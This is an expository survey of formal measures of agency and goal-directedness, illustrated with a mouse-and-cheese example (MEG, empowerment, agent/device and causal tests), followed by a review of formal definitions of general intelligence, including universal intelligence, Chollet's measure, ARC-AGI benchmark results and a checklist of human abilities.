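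The agent here, adapted from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. On each trial, an experimenter places cheese in the left or right square with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one square, towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. For comparison, a second mouse moves at random, a third always approaches the cheese and a fourth always avoids it.

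### How well a goal predicts the mouse

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

To calculate MEG, a researcher first chooses a goal to test, in the form of a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The researcher then has to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. The goal alone does not settle that, because a mouse can pursue cheese skilfully or clumsily. So for every average utility that a mouse could achieve, the researcher takes the most random way of behaving that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single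 choice between two moves, these ways of behaving all have the form

P(towards the cheese) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse tosses a coin. If β is very large, it always approaches the cheese.

The researcher picks the β that predicts the real mouse best. Here that is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The last step is to take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the mouse's moves and subtract the same figure for a coin toss:

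MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

Scores are measured in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The random mouse scores 0, because no value of β predicts it better than a coin toss. The mouse that always approaches the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. The mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a large negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by saying that the measure captures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can negate the score of a system that does worse than random.

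Multiplying the utilities by a constant or adding one to them does not change MEG, because β adjusts to compensate. Earlier methods lacked this property. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities alone would improve the average log-probability for the mouse that always approaches from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG is also 0 for any outcome the system cannot affect. When researchers do not know the goal, they can take the highest score over a class of utility functions, as MacDermott and colleagues did for programs in a small simulated grid.

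The score depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the utility function may refer only to the square where the mouse ends up, and not to the cheese, MEG is 0. A preference for the left square would predict left moves on every trial, but the mouse goes left on only half of them, so no such preference predicts better than chance. The mouse is therefore goal-directed towards cheese but not towards any place. If a program's own actions count as outcomes, every deterministic program gets the maximum score, given a flexible enough class of goals. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends on the choice of variables, and treat MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness. A low score may only mean that the researcher did not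 think of the right variable.

### What the mouse's moves could achieve

Empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it in 2005, and Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, writes it as

E = max I(A; S),

where A is the action or sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. Mutual information is the uncertainty about S before one knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum runs over all possible ways of choosing actions.

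If a mouse chose left and right equally often, an observer would have 0.69 nats of uncertainty about its next square, and knowing the move would remove all of it. The mouse's empowerment is therefore 0.69 nats. All four mice, including the random one, have this empowerment because the formula covers every way a mouse might choose, regardless of how it actually chooses.

The mouse that always approaches thus scores 0.69 on both measures, but only because both have the same maximum when there are two options. The two measures differ when the mouse can slip. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar mouse on ice, which slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. Knowing the chosen move now leaves 0.56 nats of uncertainty about the square the mouse reaches, so empowerment drops to 0.13. The MEG of the 0.8 mouse, calculated from the direction it chooses,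 stays at 0.19, because moving towards the cheese is still the better choice. Its advantage is halved, but doubling β gives the same predicted behaviour as before. If the mouse slips half the time, its choice makes no difference to where it ends up, and both measures are 0.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description specifies the system's response to each input, while an agent description names a goal that the system pursues with some rate of error. The method starts with even odds between the two and uses Bayes' rule to update the odds as the system acts.

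Suppose the mouse approaches the cheese in 8 trials out of 10. Its sequence of moves has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067 under a rule of approaching with probability 0.8, and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 under a coin toss. The data therefore favour the 0.8 rule by about 6.9 to 1. MEG is the average logarithm of this ratio per move, so it contains the same information as the comparison with chance. Here MEG is 0.193, and exp(10 × 0.193) gives the ratio of 6.9. Ten trials are weak evidence, though, since a random mouse would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time.

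A reflex could also explain the mouse's moves, besides a goal or a coin toss. If the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left with probability 0.8, and if the cheese is on the right, it goes right with probability 0.8. This reflex predicts the moves exactly as well as the goal does, so the data give no reason to prefer either one, and the answer depends entirely on the prior, which is how probable the researcher thought each description was beforehand.

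Orseau and colleagues do not compare two single rules but two weighted averages over many rules. Their average over agents allows for every error rate from 0 to 1. Their average over devices gives each input its own unknown response probabilities, so in a simple version for the mouse there is one unknown for cheese on the left and another for cheese on the right. If the mouse approaches in 4 trials out of 5 on each side, the formulas give

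agent: 1 / (11 × 45) = 1/495,

device: 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900.

The odds favour an agent by 1.8 to 1, but only because the agent description has one unknown to estimate and the device description has two. The goal predicts nothing that the reflex doesn't also predict. If the device description used a single error rate for both sides, the odds would be even. After 100 trials with the same proportions, the odds of agent over device are still only about 5 to 1, while the odds of the 0.8 rule over chance are more than 200 million to 1.

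| Mouse | MEG towards cheese | Empowerment | Agent against device after 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (5 approaches) | 0 | 0.69 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Approaches with probability 0.8 (8 approaches) | 0.19 | 0.69 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Always approaches | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Always avoids | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 to 1 |

This test rates even the random mouse as slightly more likely to be an agent, which suggests that it is not much use for such a simple creature. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that when a system has only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has such a short description that citing a goal cannot shorten it.

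The test does better in larger worlds. Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to one of the balloons, they favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1, because the route called for different moves in different places and a single goal accounted for all of them. The same reasoning explains why people see a program that plays Go as wanting to win, since its goal can be stated in a few words but a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

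*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows that a description in terms of goals and beliefs can uniquely identify a system only if the system is deterministic. Goals and beliefs could therefore fully specify the mouse that always approaches the cheese, but not the one that approaches it with probability 0.8.

### Whether the mouse would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. They use the rock as a second objection to Orseau and colleagues, whose test is based only on what a system actually does and could misclassify a lucky fit as the pursuit of a goal.

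The test requires experiments. The researcher draws a causal diagram with three variables: the mouse's move, its position afterwards, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which determines how it responds to the others. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the one for the cheese is where the cheese usually lies, and the one for the move is the mouse's decision rule. The researcher changes one mechanism, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether the decision rule changes too. If the chance that the cheese is on the right drops from 90% to 10%, a mouse that is trying to get cheese should start going left.

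Further experiments separate goals from means. If the researcher stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse keeps adapting to the location of the cheese even if getting the cheese has no further effects, so the cheese is a goal. If its moves no longer affect anything, it should stop adapting altogether. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. The 0.8 mouse does not always choose optimally, so the theorem does not cover it, although the experiment still makes sense.

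The result for the 0.8 mouse depends on whether it would adapt if the ice changed, which its behaviour so far has not shown. Suppose the experimenter reverses the ice, so that the mouse always slides in the direction opposite to its move. A mouse that learns will begin to move away from the cheese 80% of the time and will still get it on 80% of trials. A mouse with a fixed reflex will keep moving towards the cheese and get it on only 20%. Before the reversal, the two mice behave identically and have the same MEG, empowerment and odds of being an agent.

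By this definition, most programs trained by trial and error are not agents once training ends, since they no longer adapt to changes in the effects of their actions. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different program if those effects had been different. A thermostat alone is not an agent either, but the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight rather than a defect, because they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition under the name "functional agency".

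Biehl and Virgo take the opposite approach in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). They ignore how a machine came about and check whether one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden world in which it is solving a decision problem. Even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences that world. MEG and empowerment would both be 0 for such a machine, because it cannot affect its real surroundings.

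MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal test depends on how one draws the diagram. In their version of the mouse example, the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes on each trial, and the procedure of Kenton and colleagues finds no agent. The procedure does find one if one redraws the same causal structure with some variables labelled as mechanisms, but the mathematics doesn't determine which variables should be labelled this way.

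Kenton and colleagues partly answer this complaint when they describe repeated trials. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the trials, so the mouse can learn from it, while a change to an ordinary variable affects one trial that has already begun. Two researchers who follow this rule should label most diagrams the same way. MEG is also open to a similar complaint, since the mouse's score drops from 0.19 to 0 when one considers its position and leaves out the cheese.

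MacDermott and colleagues also concede that the causal test has an important advantage. MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured, and a goal that predicts well there may fail elsewhere. They suggest calculating MEG under interventions as well, and the reversed ice shows how this could work. Calculated on the reversed ice alone, MEG is 0.19 for both mice, since getting the cheese 20% of the time is as far from chance as getting it 80% of the time. The result changes if half the trials are on normal ice, half are on reversed ice, and a single β has to predict all of them. The mouse that learns makes the move that leads to the cheese 80% of the time in both conditions and still scores 0.19. The reflex mouse makes that move 80% of the time on normal ice and 20% of the time on reversed ice, which averages out to chance, so its score falls to 0. With data from both conditions,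 MEG can therefore distinguish the two mice, as the causal test does.

### The claim that agency depends on a frame

Some researchers doubt that any such measure can describe the system alone. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from an account in which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

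The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can shift, as in the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action depends on which variables one includes in the causal diagram, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the program's rule counts. Goals are the hardest case. One can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of doing so. One can also describe any system as indifferent to everything, since any behaviour is consistent with indifference.

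MEG handles the last example easily. The assumption that the 0.8 mouse is indifferent predicts its moves no better than a coin toss, whereas the assumption that it wants cheese predicts them better by 0.19 nats per move. The broken thermostat is a more serious problem. A mouse that always goes left, ignoring the cheese, scores 0 for wanting cheese but 0.69, the maximum, for preferring the left square. The causal test would separate this mouse from one that really wants to be on the left, because only the second would change its moves on reversed ice. So the example is a reason not to rely on behaviour from a single environment, but it does not show that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary.

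The calculations for the 0.8 mouse support Abel and colleagues to the extent that its MEG score changes with the choice of variables. But a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be well defined. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, and physicists can convert one into the other. MEG has at least one conversion rule of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some set of intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. Behaviour that shows a goal for next week must therefore also show one for tomorrow. For the mouse, the intermediate variables are its position and the location of the cheese. Its MEG towards the two together is 0.19, as the theorem requires, although it is 0 towards position alone.

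Few other rules of this kind exist, and for most pairs of frames nobody knows how to convert one score into another. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof. They also mention a principle that might guide the choice, which is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains best. If that works, the choice is not arbitrary. Researchers comparing two measures need to fix the boundary, the variables and the outcomes first, because otherwise a difference between the scores may come from the frames rather than the measures.

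### The claim that goal-directedness is not objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their arguments are variations on the mouse example.

In one case, there is no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks just like one pursuing its goal as well as possible. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that MEG may already deal with the stone, because it is 0 whenever a system cannot affect the outcome, but they think the result for the black hole depends on how one formalises "affect". The definition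 settles that case too, because if both moves have the same expected utility, the formula gives each a probability of one half whatever β is, so MEG is 0.

They reply that 0 is then also the highest score possible, so the mouse without cheese is as goal-directed as it could be. This seems to misread the scale. A score of 0 means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance, which is true of the mouse without cheese. The example does show a limit of MEG, though, because a hungry mouse in an empty maze may want cheese as much as ever, and MEG cannot detect that. Rajcic and Søgaard mention work on language models that first estimates a system's abilities and then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. That would help distinguish a mouse that lacks the skill from one that lacks the goal, but it would not reveal a goal that the mouse has no opportunity to pursue.

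The objection about the level of detail is stronger. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or relief from hunger, and we may not know whether it would still approach if it could eat the cheese only later. If all these goals predict the same moves, they all get the same MEG. An experimenter can separate any two of them, for instance by offering bread, but can always think of a finer distinction, so it is impossible to state the mouse's goal with complete precision. This is less of a problem for measuring how strongly goal-directed the mouse is, because when the goal is unknown, MEG is the best score over all the candidates, and we can calculate it without knowing which of the tied goals is correct.

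A further example adds a second mouse that wants the same cheese. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A researcher can treat the second mouse as part of the environment and score only the first, but the score will be misleading if the mice respond to each other, for example by bluffing. This matters for AI systems that work with people or other AI systems. The example shows that goal-directedness is hard to compute in such cases, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to compute. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

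They are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance, and they conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. That is a lot to infer from the raw weights of simple networks trained on two artificial tasks. Researchers who probe language models usually study a network's activations, which may be easier to interpret than its weights.

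How far Rajcic and Søgaard still disagree with MacDermott and colleagues depends on what "objective" means. If an objective measure must be independent of every modelling choice, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that MEG is not objective, and MacDermott and colleagues do not claim that it is. If everyone who makes the same choices only has to get the same answer, MEG is objective, since anyone who considers this mouse, these moves and this cheese will calculate 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

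### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make the sceptical argument with the most mathematical support in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI system acts as if it had a model of the world and chooses whatever that model implies is best, and that the model is correct about the effects of the system's decisions in its usual environment. They prove that even under these assumptions, an observer often cannot tell what the system will do in a new environment.

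Bellot and his co-authors give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 0 helps 40%, and blood pressure also plays a part. The system must then treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and his co-authors construct two models of the world that match on everything an observer could have seen in the original environment. In one, treatment 1 would now help 80% of patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. A system with the first model will choose treatment 1 and a system with the second will choose treatment 0, even though their past behaviour is the same.

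The same thing can happen to the mouse. Suppose a lamp has always shone above the cheese. One mouse believes that cheese appears wherever the lamp shines, while another believes that somebody points the lamp at the cheese. Both want cheese, and both have always gone to the light. If the experimenter now moves the lamp by hand, the first mouse will follow it and the second will have no reason to.

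In these examples, the observer knows the AI's goal and is uncertain only about its beliefs. The observer can infer less if the goal is also unknown. When the goal is known, Bellot and colleagues can show that the expected advantage of treatment 1, as the AI sees it, is between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI pursues a different measure of health, and the observer knows only that this measure counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who recover, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, they can't use the AI's behaviour to rule out any value on the scale. The same is true if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not how.

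The theorems limit what can be predicted from given data, but they do not make prediction impossible. Observed behaviour is sometimes enough to prove that the system will not choose a certain option, which could matter a great deal if that option is dangerous. Observing the system in more environments narrows the range further. The score of 0.19 still stands, because MEG describes what the mouse did under the conditions of the test, but the theorems undermine using that score to forecast behaviour under different conditions. Agreement between two measures in one environment does not solve this problem, since both rely on the same incomplete data.

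### Which disagreements are about the same quantity

We can test whether two definitions measure the same quantity by changing one thing about the mouse or its world at a time and seeing which scores change.

| Change | MEG towards cheese | Empowerment | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse approaches every time, not 80% of the time | Rises from 0.19 to 0.69 | Stays at 0.69 | Same answer |
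| The mouse slips on a quarter of its moves | Stays at 0.19 | Falls from 0.69 to 0.13 | Same answer |
| The mouse loses its ability to learn | Stays at 0.19 | Stays at 0.69 | Changes from agent to non-agent |

Each change affects only one column, a pattern that no single underlying quantity could produce. As calculated here, MEG reflects how reliably the mouse pursues a goal, empowerment reflects how much control the world allows it, and the causal test reflects whether it would adjust if its actions had new consequences. MEG and empowerment could therefore rank a set of AI systems differently without either being wrong, just as height and weight can rank people differently. Because they measure different constructs, a weak correlation between them would not be a failure of convergent validity.

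The disagreement between MEG and the agent/device test is of a different kind. Both depend on how well a goal predicts behaviour, and they give the same answer in different units when the goal is the 0.8 rule and is compared with chance. They disagree because Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a set of reflexes instead. Researchers can settle this by agreeing on what to compare the goal with, though they may find it hard to agree on which reflexes count as simple. The sign of the score for the mouse that always avoids cheese is a convention, which they can settle even more easily.

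MEG and the causal test can disagree because they use different data or because they describe different systems. For the reflex mouse, both measure the extent to which behaviour depends on its consequences. They disagree when the researcher calculates MEG in one environment, but agree when the calculation covers normal and reversed ice together. More data would not remove the other source of disagreement, which is that Kenton and colleagues may count the training process as the agent, while MEG scores the behaviour of the finished program.

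## Formal definitions of general intelligence

Every score in the mouse example was for one goal in one small world. A definition of general intelligence has to cover many goals and worlds and specify how much success in each counts. Researchers have proposed several definitions that do this before anyone collects a score. One covers every world a computer could simulate and gives the simplest ones the most weight. Another is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and a third uses a list of abilities from human psychology.

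### Reward weighted by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, so an environment that pays out for winning at chess tests chess, and one that pays out for guessing coin tosses tests guessing. No environment pays more than 1 in total. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

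Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

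The reason for these weights is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one. Agents that expect simple patterns do better on average under these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

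Legg and Hutter rank a few agents. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and acts at random 10% of the time. This is because Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment but is useless in the simplest others, while the crude learner gets some reward in almost every environment. A learner that also remembers the previous step ranks higher, and one that plans a step ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

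No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### What a change of weights can do

Program length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A description that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and this can reverse a ranking of agents.

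| | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Total with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.4625 |

Although neither agent's behaviour has changed, A ranks above B when environment 1 has more than 1.5 times the weight of environment 2, and below B when it has less than 1.5 times.

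A theorem limits how much program lengths can change when one reference machine is replaced by another. The limit is a constant, the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. But the ranking can still change within that limit. The weights in the example correspond to programs of 1 and 3 bits on one machine and 3 and 1 bits on the other, so a constant of 2 bits is enough to put B ahead.

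Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, and found that natural choices of machine had little effect on the ranking of their own simple agents. Leike and Hutter (2015) studied the case without such restrictions in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and all their results are negative.

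One proof chooses the test's weights so that AIXI scores badly. It constructs an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. This environment gets 99% of the total weight, and all the others share the remaining 1%. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The weights still satisfy the formal requirements because every environment has a positive weight.

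Another proof changes AIXI's own initial beliefs. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, AIXI can start with a strong belief that the world is normal as long as it behaves that way, but that any other action will end all reward forever. AIXI will then do nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward from that. It never discovers that the belief is false, because a world with the penalty and a world without it look identical to an agent that never acts otherwise. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's score can be made arbitrarily close to the lowest possible in this way. They also prove that, with a suitable reference machine, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

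The choice of universal Turing machine matters less for prediction than for action. A program that predicts a sequence sees the next item whether or not it guessed correctly, so a bad starting belief causes only a limited number of errors, but an agent learns only about the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, concludes that for this reason no theorem can show AIXI's performance to be nearly independent of the machine.

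If A had scored 0.9 in both environments, it would have beaten B under any weights. Leike and Hutter show that no agent can beat another this way over all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly its choices and punishes those of a given rival. So if two agents perform differently anywhere, either can come out ahead, depending on the weights.

These constructions are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. The physicist Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines simulate each other, but his procedure has no solution. Another approach allows only machines that can imitate an agreed standard machine with a short program. This requirement alone excludes little, because a machine that makes AIXI obey a rule until AIXI's expected reward falls below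 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. One can also require that the standard machine be able to imitate the new one with a short program, which excludes machines that enforce complicated rules more readily than those that enforce simple ones, like doing nothing. Both requirements still depend on which machine is chosen as the standard.

Υ is therefore a family of measures, one for each reference machine. Researchers who fix the machine in advance will agree on the ranking, just as fixing the frame in advance lets them agree on agency scores. They could also repeat the calculation on several simple machines and trust only the comparisons that hold on all of them. The proofs do not establish how often reasonable choices of machine produce different rankings.

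### Giving the test to people

Legg and Hutter thought people might not be far ahead of some learning algorithms on this measure, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a test derived from universal intelligence, in which the test-taker moves between the cells of small artificial worlds and has to work out where rewards will appear. They gave it to human volunteers through a graphical interface, and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people and the algorithm got similar scores.

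The test probably left out most of what makes humans more intelligent than Q-learning. Its worlds were small and unfamiliar, so the volunteers could make little use of language or prior knowledge. Larger worlds might have given them an advantage, but the definition is also part of the problem. It halves an environment's weight with each added bit of complexity, so the score depends mostly on very simple environments, where a table of past rewards works well.

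### Skill and the experience behind it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data. Chollet's formula gives more credit for tasks that differ from what the system has encountered before, and divides by the prior knowledge and experience the system needed. If two programs start with the same prior knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

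Legg and Hutter think it is a mistake to include resource limits in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They object to counting computation, while Chollet's formula counts knowledge and data. Fast learners also score somewhat higher on universal intelligence (Υ), since an agent collects little reward while it is still learning. The two measures differ mainly in how they treat prior knowledge. An agent with the right answers built in would score well on Υ and badly on Chollet's measure.

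The relevant knowledge a language model brings to a task is hard to calculate, so Chollet designed a benchmark that tries to hold it constant. In the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether such a result is evidence of intelligence or of a weakness in the benchmark, and its subtitle states that o3 is not an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

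A high score on the benchmark no longer shows that a model needed little experience. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the latest version, explains that developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. When the benchmark's makers tested Gemini 3, its reasoning used the correct code for which number stands for which colour, which they had not given it.

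ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, but gets no instructions and has to discover what counts as winning. For each completed level, the score is

(actions taken by the human baseline / actions taken by the AI)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

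The square can reverse a ranking, much as the choice of reference machine can. Suppose system C finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as the baseline, while system D matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the rest. C scores 25% and D scores 40%. Without the square, C would score 50% and D would still score 40%. The makers chose the square to penalise inefficient play heavily, which is in the spirit of Chollet's definition, but the definition does not require this particular penalty.

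Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The reported 100% human solve rate therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it.

### Late 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the same model scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. All three tests are based on one definition of intelligence, so under that definition a model's distance from the human level depended almost entirely on the version of the test.

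The gap closed within months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for newer models.

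| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Under equal conditions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, although GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest published score. The three models with two scores rank in the same order in both columns, but the adapter shrinks the gap between the best and worst of them from about 20 points to 2.5.

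Constantin (2026) concludes that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The ARC-AGI-3 paper offers some support for being strict about harnesses. With a harness that researchers had tailored to a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained human ideas about how to play, and these did not transfer.

The provider adapters are different, because keeping a record of one's own reasoning helps with almost any long task. OpenAI made this case in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, its GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software retained its reasoning. Whether the memory belongs to the system or to its surroundings is the boundary question that Abel and colleagues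 raised about agency. The adapter score seems the better guide to what a complete product can do, and the standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6.2 Astra with its adapter has reached that standard on these games, and the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that demand new ideas. A new version is reasonable because a set of games can only sample the skills that humans can acquire. However, the benchmark keeps changing while the definition stays fixed, so a system that scores 100% on one version may score near zero on the next.

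### A checklist of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory groups narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a sequence, into broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing. Above these is a general factor that accounts for the correlations between the broad abilities. Freiesleben notes that most psychologists accept the general factor as a description of those correlations, but that its nature is still disputed.

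The definition has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
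| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
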